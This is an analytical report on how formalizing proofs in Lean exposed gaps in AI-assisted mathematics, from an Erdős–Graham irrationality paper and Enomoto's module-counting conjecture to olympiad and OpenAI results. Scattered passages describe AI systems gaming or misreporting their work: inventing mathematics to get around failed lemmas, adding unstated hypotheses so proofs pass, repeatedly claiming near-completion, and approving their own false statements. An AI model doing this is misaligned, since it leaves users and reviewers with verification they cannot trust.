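The step is true wherever the proof needs it. Suppose a late peak aᵣ₊₁ came directly after a slow term aᵣ. The sequence never decreases, so each of the first r terms would be less than eʳ, and their product would be less than e^(r²). In Case C the next term is smaller than a fixed power of that product, so log aᵣ₊₁ would be at most a constant times r². But log aᵣ₊₁ is more than φʳ⁺¹ at a late peak, and φʳ⁺¹ eventually exceeds any constant times r². So a late peak never comes directly after a slow term, and the situation in the example can arise only early in a sequence, where the proof doesn't need the step.

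This makes the defect a gap rather than a false step. Zhang and colleagues write that Case C "explicitly permits" aᵣ to be slow. That is true of the condition about slow terms alone, but the other condition in Case C rules it out for late peaks. They also call the step "the analytic heart of the general theorem", which describes the gap's location better than its seriousness. Changing "p < r" to "p ≤ r" closes the gap, and a referee who noticed it might have listed it among the typos. Noticing it is harder than fixing it because the sentence reads naturally.

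Anyone can confirm the gap by reading the January version of the paper, but the account of how LeanMarathon found and repaired it comes only from Zhang and colleagues. They call the result Proposition 9, but it is Proposition 11 in the January version, so they may have used a different version. They don't mention telling Barreto and colleagues about the gap, and there is no known reply or corrected version.

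### Errors in the blueprint

LeanMarathon had itself introduced most of the defects it repaired in this run. One was in its version of an estimate that the paper uses to control the tail. The estimate bounds a certain sum by a constant times (log x)^(1+η)/x, where x is the first number in a list and η ≥ 0. In the paper, every number in the list is at least e, so the logarithm is at least 1. The blueprint's conditions allowed the logarithm to be 0 while the sum stayed positive, and a worker found that the estimate then reduced to 1 ≤ 0.

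The mistake arose in translation, so it isn't an error in the paper. In another of the 16 issues, the blueprint numbered a sequence differently from the paper.

In an earlier version of LeanMarathon, the refiner had access only to the blueprint, so it couldn't tell a bad translation from a gap in the paper. Whenever a lemma failed, it invented new mathematics to get around the obstacle. After about twelve days and 137 issues, the file had 12,910 lines and 26 `sorry`s, and the system had proved none of the four theorems. People who compared the blueprint with the paper found that one of the invented conditions was "not the paper's Case (C)". Anyone who read the 137 issues as a list of faults in the paper would have been badly misled.

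### Who wrote the step

Zhang and colleagues chose this paper partly because AI systems had helped discover the proofs, and they think readers need a formal check in such cases. The gap, however, probably came from the human authors.

Barreto and colleagues report that Aletheia solved the original problem, and that they then relaxed the growth condition and extended the result to longer products. Gemini Deep Think proposed a broader theorem and proved it together with Aletheia. The authors then weakened that theorem's conditions, drawing on a 1975 paper by Erdős. They say people did all of the writing.

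Case C is needed only after this last step. Aletheia's solution to Problem 1051 contains no peaks and no division into cases. The broader theorem that the AI systems proved required aₙ^(1/φⁿ), or its equivalent for longer products, to tend to infinity. Under that condition only finitely many terms can be slow, so Case C never occurs. The last step weakened the condition to require only that the values be unbounded, which made Case C possible.

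The gap isn't in their source, Erdős's *Some Problems and Results on the Irrationality of the Sum* (1975), which handles the simpler sum 1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … with a similar division into cases. At the corresponding step, Erdős took the last slow term at a position "not exceeding" that of the peak. He numbered a peak by its large term, which is r + 1 in the newer paper's numbering, so his wording includes position r. The later authors numbered the peak one place earlier and wrote "below", which leaves r out. The slip may have happened when they changed the numbering, but this is a guess.

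This evidence doesn't prove that a person made the mistake. The paper's abstract describes everything beyond the original solution as largely the product of "human-AI interactions", and an author could have worked out Case C with a chatbot without recording it. Drafts or chat logs might show who made the mistake, but the authors don't mention releasing any. We do know that the strict inequalities in the original solution came from the model, because DeepMind's team committed to publishing Aletheia's unedited output and noted its errors.

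The same difficulty will arise with other joint papers. Authors who declare their use of AI usually do so for whole theorems or stages of a project, if they give any detail, but a gap may consist of a single symbol. A person can also introduce an error while rewriting a model's correct argument, or copy a model's error into a passage they otherwise wrote themselves.

The gap in Case C is best classed as AI-assisted. It doesn't meet the requirement that an AI system wrote the faulty passage, and the available evidence suggests that none did. On the scale of reliance, it belongs at the highest level, which is for papers by specialists. At least one of the five authors, Vjekoslav Kovač, had already published on the irrationality of closely related sums. The authors also thank Terence Tao for comments on an earlier version, but they don't say whether that version included Case C.

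## Gaps that human and AI reviewers had missed

Readers can see the gap in the Erdős–Graham paper, but it is unclear who wrote that part. In a paper finished in August 2026, Haruhisa Enomoto recorded which AI model wrote each argument and on what day formalization exposed gaps in two of them. He doesn't describe the gaps, which several AI reviews had missed. A month earlier, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard had read through an AI-written text himself and overlooked a false claim.

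### Two ways of counting modules

Enomoto (2026), in *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories*, compares two ways of choosing families of modules. A module is a vector space on which the elements of an algebra act. For one of the simplest algebras, it amounts to two vector spaces, V and W, and a linear map from V to W. Every finite-dimensional module over this algebra splits into copies of three building blocks:

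- S, in which V is a line and W is zero
- T, in which V is zero and W is a line
- P, in which both are lines and the map identifies them

A part of a module is a submodule if the map sends it into itself. T is a submodule of P, but S isn't, because the map carries V into W. Collapsing a submodule to zero gives a quotient, and the quotient of P by T is S.

A family consists of some of the building blocks and all their sums, and its size is the number of those blocks. It is quotient-closed if it contains every quotient of its members and submodule-closed if it contains every submodule of its members. So a family that contains P must also contain S if it is quotient-closed, and T if it is submodule-closed.

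| Size | Quotient-closed families | Submodule-closed families |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty family | the empty family |
| 1 | {S}, {T} | {S}, {T} |
| 2 | {S, T}, {S, P} | {S, T}, {T, P} |
| 3 | {S, T, P} | {S, T, P} |

At size two the families differ, but there are two of each kind. Enomoto conjectures that the two counts agree at every size, for every algebra with finitely many building blocks. In this small example, a symmetry that swaps submodules and quotients guarantees that they agree, but many algebras have no such symmetry. One of these is the largest algebra that Enomoto checked by computer, which has 140 building blocks and about 6.4 billion quotient-closed families. Its counts agree at all 141 sizes.

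The paper proves the conjecture for several classes of algebra. It also proves that, over algebraically closed fields, the numbers agree at sizes zero to four and at the five largest sizes. The gaps were in the arguments for sizes three and four.

### The gaps at sizes three and four

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had proposed the conjecture on 6 July and written the first proof for size three. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had supplied the argument for size four. On 31 July Enomoto asked GPT-5.6-Sol to formalize the paper in Lean. It worked day and night until 7 August and formalized almost all of the paper. The formalization exposed the gaps on 1 August, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired both the written arguments and their Lean versions.

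Enomoto doesn't explain what was missing, so the original steps may have been false or only unjustified. The repaired proofs do show what an argument for these sizes must do.

The proof first sorts the families by which elements of the algebra act as zero on every member. For each family, these elements form an ideal, and dividing the algebra by it gives a smaller algebra over which the family is still defined. The family is faithful over this smaller algebra, meaning that only the zero element acts as zero on every member. In the table, {S, P} is already faithful. The map from V to W acts as zero on {S, T}, so that family belongs to a smaller algebra without the map. To count all the families of a given size, the proof counts the faithful ones over each smaller algebra and adds up the results.

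Every faithful quotient-closed family over an algebra contains a fixed core of building blocks. Faithful submodule-closed families have a core too, usually a different one, but with the same number of blocks, d. This settles most of size three:

- If d is more than three, there is no faithful family of size three on either side.
- If d is exactly three, the core is the only one.
- If d is one or two, the proof needs a list of the algebras in question. There are four, and the example above is the only one of them that has three building blocks. Its one family of size three contains everything, so it counts once on each side.

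Size four works the same way, except that the list must include every algebra with d up to three. Most of these are Nakayama algebras, which a separate theorem covers. The proof counts the families of the other six one by one.

A proof that checks a list of cases fails if the list is incomplete. A reader who checks every listed case may not notice that one is missing, but Lean leaves the missing case as an open goal, like the case n = 0 in the proof that n ≤ n². There is no evidence that the original proofs overlooked an algebra, and they may have looked quite different from the later versions, because Enomoto and the models simplified several arguments and recast others.

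Enomoto reports no gaps in the most difficult part of the paper, the proof for representation-directed algebras. GPT-5.6-Sol based this proof on an unexpected construction. The proof takes up about twenty pages, compared with only a few for the published arguments for sizes three and four.

### Who had reviewed them

Enomoto writes that several independent AI reviews missed the gaps, but he doesn't say which models did them or what he asked them to look for. He lists Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol as having reviewed the manuscript repeatedly. However, he and the models restarted that manuscript from scratch on 30 July, two days before the gaps were found, so many of those reviews must have come later. The ones that missed the gaps probably examined an earlier draft or the separate proofs.

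Enomoto had done research in this area before he left academia in 2024, so he could have judged the arguments himself, but he only began reading the AI-written proofs in detail around the time he restarted the manuscript. The case therefore belongs at the second level of the scale of reliance, where AI reviewers had passed a proof but no specialist had yet worked through it.

GPT-5.6-Sol produced the argument for size four and was also the system in use when the gap was found, so it was evidently able to recognize the problem. A model reviewing a proof in prose can approve it without working through every step, but a model writing the proof in Lean can't finish until it has closed every goal. This explains the late discovery better than any difference in skill between the author and the reviewers.

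All of this rests on Enomoto's own account. There is little reason to doubt it, since he gives exact dates, names the model behind each proof, and is unflattering about his own methods. The Lean code is public, but a finished formalization confirms only that the theorem is true, not what was wrong with the first draft.

### Hypotheses that the paper did not have

On 9 August, a comparison of the Lean code with the manuscript revealed another problem with the eight-day formalization. The formal proofs of two parts of the main theorem relied on extra hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions, so the Lean theorem was weaker than the one planned for publication.

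The claim that n ≤ n² for every natural number shows how this can happen. A formalizer who can't deal with n = 0 could write:

```
theorem square_bound (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : n ≤ n * n
```

The hypothesis h excludes the awkward case. Because h is part of the statement, Lean accepts the proof, which contains no `sorry`, and the command that lists a theorem's axioms shows nothing unusual. A reader can notice the problem only by comparing the Lean statement with the one in the paper. *Lean Atlas* (2026), which presents software for finding the parts of a Lean project that a person needs to read, calls AI-written Lean code a "semantic hallucination" if it passes the checker but doesn't mean what the original mathematics meant.

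An added hypothesis is easy to spot in one line, but much harder to spot in the formalization of a sixty-page paper. It can also conceal a gap, because a system that fails to prove a step can list it as an assumption, and everything after it will then pass the proof checker.

Further work removed the extra hypotheses, and on 10 August the project was complete and depended on nothing outside mathlib. Enomoto doesn't say whether he or a model made the comparison. Without it, he might have announced that Lean had verified the main theorem when it had verified only part.

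Assuming a cited result as a hypothesis in a formal proof does no harm if the paper says so. AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (November 2026). The paper lists the few cited results that it also formalized and states that any formal argument using another cited comparison takes that comparison as a hypothesis.

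### The false claim that Buzzard missed

Buzzard, a mathlib maintainer at Imperial College London, describes his own oversight in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a 20 July 2026 post on his Xena Project blog. He leads an effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem and organized a workshop on it in London from 6 to 10 July. Logos Research, the company that funded the workshop, wanted to try using AI to formalize some of the background that the proof requires.

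Part of that background is the theory of finite flat group schemes. A group scheme is, roughly, a group whose elements are the solutions of polynomial equations in whatever number system one chooses. For example, the solutions of x² = 1 form a group under multiplication. In the integers, the solutions are 1 and −1. Modulo 2, these are the same number, so the equation has a single solution, which is a double root. "Finite flat" means, roughly, that the number of solutions stays the same if one counts repeated roots.

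Buzzard gave Fable and ChatGPT some classic papers on the subject and had them write an exposition together. He read it through and passed it to Logos the day before the workshop. On the first day, Logos told him that one of the claims was false and that its system had an explicit counterexample. Buzzard checked the document, found that it described a standard construction incorrectly at one point, and corrected it.

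He doesn't name the construction or print the counterexample, so it's hard to judge how easy the mistake was to see. He also doesn't say which of the two models wrote the passage. The passage misdescribed established mathematics that has been in the literature for decades, and anyone who compared it with a reliable account could have found the error.

Still, Buzzard is a very suspicious reader. He writes that nine years ago he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details, which is why he took up Lean. But he may have read this document only quickly, because he knew that Logos was about to formalize it.

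The episode belongs at the third level of the scale because a specialist had read the text and missed the defect. The text was an exposition rather than a new proof, so less depended on it than on Enomoto's arguments. The attempt to formalize the text led Logos's system to the counterexample, though Buzzard doesn't say whether the system found it in Lean or while preparing the text for Lean.

Buzzard was struck that the system had produced a counterexample instead of reporting that it couldn't follow the argument. After such a report, the author has to work out whether the step is wrong, badly explained or just difficult. A counterexample shows that the step is wrong, and the author can check it without reconstructing the argument. The only remaining doubt is whether the system translated the claim correctly, which Buzzard resolved by looking at his own document.

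The day after the workshop, a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page document with another counterexample, this time found by GPT-5.6-Sol, concerning a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, the fourth power of every element is the identity. The claimed counterexample was a group scheme of order 4 that breaks this rule.

Buzzard replied that he wasn't reading informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a Lean version. Fable produced one of 1,076 lines within four hours. Buzzard took less than five minutes to confirm that the theorem used only concepts from mathlib, that it stated what the document claimed, and that the proof compiled. He had to understand only the statement of the theorem, rather than judge every sentence of the exposition.

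### A proof that its user never trusted

Another attempt at formalization, in 2026, exposed one flaw after another and was never completed. A user of an online forum had asked Fable to prove a conjecture about natural latents, an idea from AI alignment research.

A latent is a quantity that accounts for what two observations, X and Y, have in common. If X and Y are two long series of flips of the same biased coin, the coin's bias is a latent. Once you know the bias, X tells you nothing more about Y, and you can estimate the bias well from either series alone. The conjecture is that if a latent V comes close to meeting these requirements, then so does some quantity Γ that can be computed exactly from the observations, such as a rounded estimate of the bias. More precisely, there is a constant C, the same in all cases, for which some Γ satisfies

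I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)]

Here I(X;Y|V) is the information that X and Y share once V is known, and H(Γ|X) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains once X is known.

The two researchers who proposed this once believed they had a proof with C = 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. In 2026, one of the original two researchers worked with AI models for about a month and obtained a Lean proof with C = 1771. Other participants in the discussion soon lowered the constant to below 7.

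The forum user prompted Fable in the background for about two weeks before it claimed a result with a similarly large constant. The user didn't believe the result and pushed Fable to formalize the proof in Lean. For a week, Fable kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. By then it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the user could no longer tell how much of the argument was real and gave up.

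This is a borderline case at best. An AI system wrote the proof and formalization exposed its flaws, but nobody had relied on it. The user turned to Lean because they distrusted the proof, and no one else seems to have seen it. The account is a single short comment that doesn't describe the flaws. The conjecture turned out to be true, so the flaws must have been in the proof, not the main claim.

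A long list of corrected errors can look like progress towards a proof even if the proof is no closer. The repairs in Enomoto's paper led to a finished formalization, but Fable's led to more repairs, and the user couldn't know whether the next would be the last. Each of Fable's repairs was a new argument from the same model, so there was no reason to trust it more than the passage it replaced.

Another participant used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observations, looked at the Lean statements and definitions, and reported being happy with them. The participant later admitted that the theorem covered only a weaker kind of latent than intended. The weaker kind can be recovered after any single observation is removed, while the stronger kind can be recovered from any single observation on its own. With two observations these are the same, because removing one leaves one. They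 differ only with three or more, so the mistake was easy to carry over from the original theorem.

### Why several AI approvals may count as one

Enomoto concludes that the "informal agreement" of AI systems "is not a certificate of correctness". Their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness if they tend to miss the same gaps.

Suppose each AI reviewer misses the error in 30% of flawed proofs. If the misses were independent, five reviewers would all miss it in 0.3⁵ of cases, or about 1 in 400. But suppose one flawed proof in ten has an error that no reviewer can see, and the reviewers miss other errors independently, at a rate that keeps each reviewer's total at 30%. All five then approve about 1 flawed proof in 10, and adding fifty more reviewers would hardly change this. Tests of AI proof graders usually measure how often a single reviewer fails, and these invented figures show why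 knowing that rate isn't enough.

Reviewers are likely to miss some of the same gaps. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including published proofs that customarily omit the same steps. A reviewer may also have written the proofs under review. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol wrote most of Enomoto's proofs, and both reviewed his manuscript. Human and AI reviewers also read the same prose, and if an argument leaves out a case, there is no sentence about that case for any of them to object to.

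None of this proves that shared blind spots caused the gaps at sizes three and four, since the reviews may just have been superficial. The record is also one-sided, because people seldom write up the errors that AI reviewers catch. Enomoto does mention one success. Fable 5 had at first suggested a different pattern, in which the number of quotient-closed families of each size equals the number of submodule-closed families that leave out that many building blocks. The small example in the table fits this pattern too, since its counts (1, 2, 2, 1) are the same in reverse, but GPT-5.5 quickly found an algebra that doesn't fit it.

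*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a large Lean library for the theory of machine learning, gives better evidence that an AI reviewer can keep missing the same errors. Three false statements in the library survived several rounds in which the AI agent judged its own work. One of them used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that both rises and falls. A rectangle only as tall as the left end of the curve may be far too small. For example, the curve x(1 − x) has height 0 at x = 0, so the rectangle has area 0, but the area under the curve from x = 0 to x = 1 is 1/6.

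In all three cases the agent could never replace the `sorry` with a proof, which hinted at the error. The agent treated this as a difficulty with the proof and proposed more and more drastic ways to restructure it. The errors were found only when a person constructed explicit counterexamples. *AI4SLT* therefore recommends rechecking the statement whenever a `sorry` persists. The evidence is limited because the agent was reviewing its own work and the errors were in Lean statements, not in prose, but repeating the review clearly didn't make it independent.

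The independent versions of Lean's kernel are written in different programming languages, and, as the Hindustan Times points out, a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. They are a better safeguard against shared errors than asking a second language model to read the same proof, because the second model is much less independent of the first.

In the discussion of natural latents, one participant had GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus examine the Lean proof, and both models reported that it was fine. Another participant had formalized the conjecture without AI before the proof appeared, and wrote a short piece of code to derive that version from the new theorem. The second check is much stronger, because the theorem could still be wrong only if a person and an AI system had separately misstated the conjecture in compatible ways.

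In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions*, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models and on OpenAI's Codex reviewed each other's work. Using two companies' models probably avoids some of the errors that one company's models would share. The author also had the technical details checked in Lean, then personally checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

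## Competition problems: what formalization has and has not shown

Nobody has documented an AI-written olympiad or Putnam solution that people graded as correct and that later failed when formalized in Lean. The graders may be reliable, but hardly anyone has formalized the graded solutions, so there has been little chance of finding a failure.

Competition solutions should suit this kind of test because they are short, they need little mathematics beyond the first years of university, and graders can compare them with official solutions. Nobody doubts the theorems, so formalizing a solution is useful only as a check on the written argument.

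### From Lean to prose

*Conjecturing* (2025) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with formal proofs. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the computation took two to three days, and experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean beforehand and translated the proofs back afterwards. The readable proofs were therefore human translations of proofs Lean had already checked, so there was no AI-written prose proof in which formalization could find a gap.

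At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), DeepMind and OpenAI both switched to writing proofs in ordinary language. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The olympiad's own graders marked DeepMind's solutions, while three former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's at the company's request, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* OpenAI had declined the IMO's offer of Lean versions of the problems, according to a post by its researcher Noam Brown quoted in Thaman's *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum.

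Both companies posted their solutions online, so anyone could have formalized them. In another thread, Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), a user called GasStationManager asked how hard it would be to autoformalize one of OpenAI's solutions. Nobody took up the question, and much of the thread was about whether the topic belonged on a Lean forum. Alex Meiburg, one of Aristotle's developers, found OpenAI's writing style peculiar but preferred it to that of models that write "by a standard result" to gloss over an invalid step. No formalization of either company's solutions seems to have appeared since.

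Two other systems worked on the same problems in Lean. Aristotle solved five. ByteDance's Seed Prover solved four in three days, for an official score of 30 points, and completed the first five after the competition (ByteDance Seed, 2025). Both systems found their own proofs, so their results don't show whether the proofs OpenAI and DeepMind published are correct.

### One solution out of five

Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, came closest to running the missing test. They had one copy of GPT-5 write a proof and two more look for flaws in it. If either found a flaw, a fresh copy tried again using the proof and the objection, for up to 15 rounds. This produced prose solutions to Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 IMO. Problem 3 took three rounds and Problem 1 nine.

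People judged all five solutions correct. By 7 November 2025, only the solution to Problem 3 had been formalized in Lean, and it passed. GPT-5 was poor at turning its own arguments into Lean, so a person had to write most of the code, which took much longer than expected. Le Duc and Liberti warned readers not to take any of their proofs as correct until the checking was finished.

Le Duc and Liberti also tried the method on 66 conjectures in number theory, where people found errors that the Lean check had missed. To save time, they had told OpenAI's Codex to enter as an axiom any step it could find on the web, so Lean checked only part of each argument. Specialists later rejected some of the proofs they had believed. Their results list conjecture 14 as certified in Lean even though its written proof is wrong.

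Only one formalization of a graded olympiad solution has been completed, and it succeeded. If one such solution in five had a hidden defect, a single formalization would still succeed four times out of five. Even if somebody formalized all ten solutions from OpenAI and DeepMind without finding a problem, a defect rate of 10% would produce that result about a third of the time. It would take 59 successes in a row to make a 5% rate an unlikely explanation, since that rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20. These figures also assume that each Lean proof follows the prose closely, which an AI formalizer can't be relied on to do.

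The absence of reports is weak evidence that nobody has found a flaw in a gold-medal solution, since a flaw would have been news and whoever found it would probably have announced it. A successful formalization would have attracted much less attention, so there may be some that nobody wrote up.

### Later competitions

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena, an evaluation platform run from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, submitted six sets of AI solutions to the official jury of the December 2025 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. The jury knew that AI had written them. The best set, from a DeepSeek model, scored 86%, enough to place among the top three human contestants. MathArena also entered solutions in the Miklós Schweitzer competition, whose jury didn't know that an AI system had written them. There is no sign that anyone formalized either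 group of solutions in Lean.

MathArena used three AI models to judge solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had people review every solution. GPT-5.5 scored 98%. The judges disagreed more about weaker work. Claude Opus 4.6's solutions received 66% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% from Opus itself, and 47% after human review. The human reviewers marked down arguments that the AI judges had accepted, and they needed only ordinary reading to find the errors.

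AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, solved all 12 problems of the same Putnam in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Like AlphaProof, it produced no prose proofs in which formalization could find gaps. Its proofs also reveal little about other people's proofs of the same problems. For example, one of the company's mathematicians solved Problem B4 with a single picture that matches entries on a diagonal of a matrix to entries equal to 1. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) contrasts this with AxiomProver's proof, which has 1,061 lines of bookkeeping about rows and columns.

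According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu became the first to earn a perfect 42 at the IMO that year, with solutions they had sent to the organizers for marking. An investor reported the same score for four more models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Claude had graded those solutions. No Lean check of any of the solutions is on record. In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues wrote in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking olympiad proofs still relied mainly on experts reading them.

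### Errors that Aristotle removes before anyone sees them

A system that checks its drafts in Lean before releasing anything may make many errors without producing any overturned proofs. Aristotle works this way, revising its draft and lemmas when the search for a Lean proof fails.

For the 2025 IMO, people wrote the formal statement of each problem by hand. Some problems ask for an unknown value, such as the constant in Problem 3, which is 4. A Lean theorem has to include the answer, so a language model proposed candidates for these values, and everything after that was automatic.

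The Harmonic Team write in *Aristotle* that the informal proof will typically have gaps and that some lemmas will still be mistranslated after corrections prompted by Lean's error messages. The method works because enough of the lemmas are right to help the search. At the IMO, the team ran many copies of the process in parallel, repeated the revisions several times, and retrained the model on its own attempts at the problems it hadn't yet solved. They don't report how many informal proofs or lemmas failed, so we can't compare their error rate with that of the prose solutions.

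They do print part of one faulty draft, the one for Problem 4 that confused different kinds of decreasing sequence. In this problem each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. A sequence that starts at 40 runs

40, 38, 22, 14, 10, 8, 7

and then has to stop, because 7 has only one proper divisor. In fact, once such a sequence falls, it keeps falling. Positive integers can't fall forever, so an infinite sequence never falls at all. The draft's conclusion leaves room for a sequence that falls for a while and then settles, which a correct solution has to rule out.

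A lenient grader might have treated this as a slip of wording, but Aristotle had to resolve it to finish the Lean proof. The comments in the finished file follow the checked code, so they give a corrected account of the argument. Readers of the Lean proof for Erdős Problem 650 had to work out such an account themselves.

### The grasshopper problem

Aristotle doesn't always finish a proof. Lau (2026), in *Using the Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, asked it for a complete proof of the last problem of the 2009 IMO, on which contestants averaged 0.168 points out of 7.

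A grasshopper makes n jumps to the right, each of a different whole-number length, in any order. There are n − 1 forbidden points, and the point where it stops isn't one of them. The task is to prove that some order of jumps avoids every forbidden point.

After about eight hours, Aristotle returned a Lean file with four proved lemmas and a `sorry` in place of the main theorem's proof. The lemmas are part of a plan that starts with an order of jumps that has the highest score, where the score is the sum of the allowed points the order lands on. Suppose that this order jumps a length x from a point P onto a forbidden point, and that the next jump has length y. Swapping these two jumps changes only one landing, from P + x to P + y. If P + y were allowed, the swap would raise the score above the maximum, so P + y must be forbidden too.

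The first three lemmas show that the final landing is the same in every order, that a swap changes only one landing, and where the new landing is. The fourth is the conclusion about P + y. According to Aristotle's summary, the remaining step is to count the forbidden points found this way and show that there are at least n, one more than the problem allows. The count is awkward because different swaps can lead to the same point. If the jumps are 1, 4 and 3 in that order, swapping either the first two or the last two produces a landing on 4.

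The counting step, which Lau treats as a missing part of the proof, is false for this score. One counterexample has jumps of 1, 3 and 100 and forbidden points at 3 and 100.

| Order of jumps | Landings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 100 | 1, 4, 104 | 109 |
| 1, 100, 3 | 1, 101, 104 | 206 |
| 3, 1, 100 | 3 (forbidden), 4, 104 | 108 |
| 3, 100, 1 | 3 (forbidden), 103, 104 | 207 |
| 100, 1, 3 | 100 (forbidden), 101, 104 | 205 |
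| 100, 3, 1 | 100 (forbidden), 103, 104 | 207 |

The first two orders avoid the forbidden points, but the two orders with the highest score, 207, do not. For those two, the swap argument yields only the points 3 and 100, so there is no contradiction. The theorem and the four lemmas are true, but proving the theorem from the lemmas would take a different score or another idea.

The `sorry` did not indicate this. Aristotle never presented the proof as finished, and Lau made clear that the theorem remained unproved, so no proof was overturned.

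### When a failure in Lean counts against a proof

A correct argument can be very hard to formalize. Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam asks which patterns of rises and falls occur in the most orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. Axiom's mathematicians could sketch their proof in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver, using the same basic idea, needed 518 minutes and 2,054 lines of Lean. Stopping it after 500 minutes would have left an unfinished file for a sound argument. Even A1, traditionally one of the easiest problems, took 110 minutes and 652 lines, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

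Visual steps are especially hard to formalize. A human solver of Problem 1 at the 2025 IMO can assume without proof that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. The Harmonic Team call this geometrically obvious but cumbersome to justify in Lean, and Aristotle avoided the step with a more algebraic proof.

Software for teaching students to write proofs gives some idea of how often formalization fails on correct proofs. *LeanTutor* (2026) reports tests in which an AI system formalized between 7% and 27% of correct proofs, depending on the method. For incorrect proofs the range was 13% to 30%, so a failure gave almost no indication of whether the proof was right. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged 56 proofs from user studies to be fully correct, but the system marked 11 as containing an error and four as incomplete. Stronger systems will fail less often, but a failure alone still won't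 show whether the proof or the formalizer caused it.

Refuting a step requires a counterexample or a Lean proof that the step, correctly translated, is false. When the Harmonic Team ran Aristotle on several chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook, Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written and gave an explicit counterexample to each. It returned no counterexample for the grasshopper plan, although one exists with only three jumps.

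## When the Lean proof is valid and the written proof is not

A finished Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the informal proof published beside it is correct. The kernel checks only the Lean proof, and the formalizer may have followed the informal proof, added to it or replaced parts of it. For Problem 650, Aristotle replaced the faulty map in the informal proof, and van Doorn and colleagues noticed only afterwards.

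A successful formalization is still some evidence that the written proof is sound, because it rules out a false theorem and sound arguments are usually easier to formalize than flawed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five informal proofs of true theorems has a false step, and that a system formalizes 90% of the theorems with sound proofs and 60% of those with flawed ones. Out of 100 theorems, it formalizes 72 with sound proofs and 12 with flawed ones, so one in seven of its successes has a flawed written proof. A stronger system can provide weaker evidence. If it could prove all 100 theorems regardless of the quality of the written proofs, the flawed share of its successes would return to one in five.

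### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by an unreleased model, each with a written proof and a Lean proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model, and the model then formalized each argument. A gap repaired during formalization would therefore have remained in the written proof unless someone also corrected the manuscript.

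Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no `sorry`, and took this to mean that every step of the ten formalized proofs was verified. That claim is about the Lean code, but a reader could easily think it also covers the 249-page manuscript. According to a note described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), people only have to read each formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. But anyone who wants to build on the written arguments has to check those too.

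A Lean proof can make this seem less urgent. Chapter 6 of the manuscript improves a theorem that Henry Yuen proved in 2016. The day after the release, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) presumed that the new proof was correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization", and said that it would take time to digest. Yuen also disliked the write-up, which spends a long time on routine preparation and then introduces its main idea without comment. Normally a paper like that would have made Yuen suspicious.

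### The disputed lemma in Chapter 6

The chapter is about games in which a referee asks two players one question each. The players can't communicate but may share entangled quantum particles. If they can't win a single game with certainty, their chance of winning n copies played at once should shrink as n grows. Yuen had proved that it shrinks at least polynomially, and the chapter proves that it shrinks exponentially.

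An early lemma helps turn a good strategy for all the games into a good strategy for one. Let θ be the probability that the players win all n games, and let δ be a number between 0 and 1 for which log(1/θ)/δ is less than n. The lemma gives a set D of at most log(1/θ)/δ games such that, if the players win every game in D, their average chance of winning each of the remaining games is at least 1 − δ. For example, if they win all of 100 games with probability 1% and δ is 0.1, then D has at most 46 games, and after winning those, their average chance of winning each of the others is at least 90%.

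The proof builds D one game at a time, starting with none. Each stage uses the average chance of losing a remaining game, given that the players have won every game already in D. If this average is above δ, some remaining game has a chance of loss above δ, and the proof adds that game to D. The probability of winning every game in D then falls to less than 1 − δ times what it was. This probability can't fall below θ, so the process must stop. In the example, 44 additions would push it below 0.9⁴⁴, which is less than 1%, so there are at most 43 additions.

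In August 2026 Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki reported an error in this proof. As they read it, the test for continuing used the average chance of winning a remaining game, while the next step needed a game with a large chance of loss. In their counterexample, δ = 0.1 and the players have a 95% chance of winning both of two games and a 5% chance of losing both. The average chance of winning is 0.95, which is above 0.1, so the process continues. But each game has only a 5% chance of loss, so there is no game to add. The repair is to test the average chance of loss instead. That average is 0.05, so the process stops at once with D empty, and the lemma holds because 0.95 is at least 0.9.

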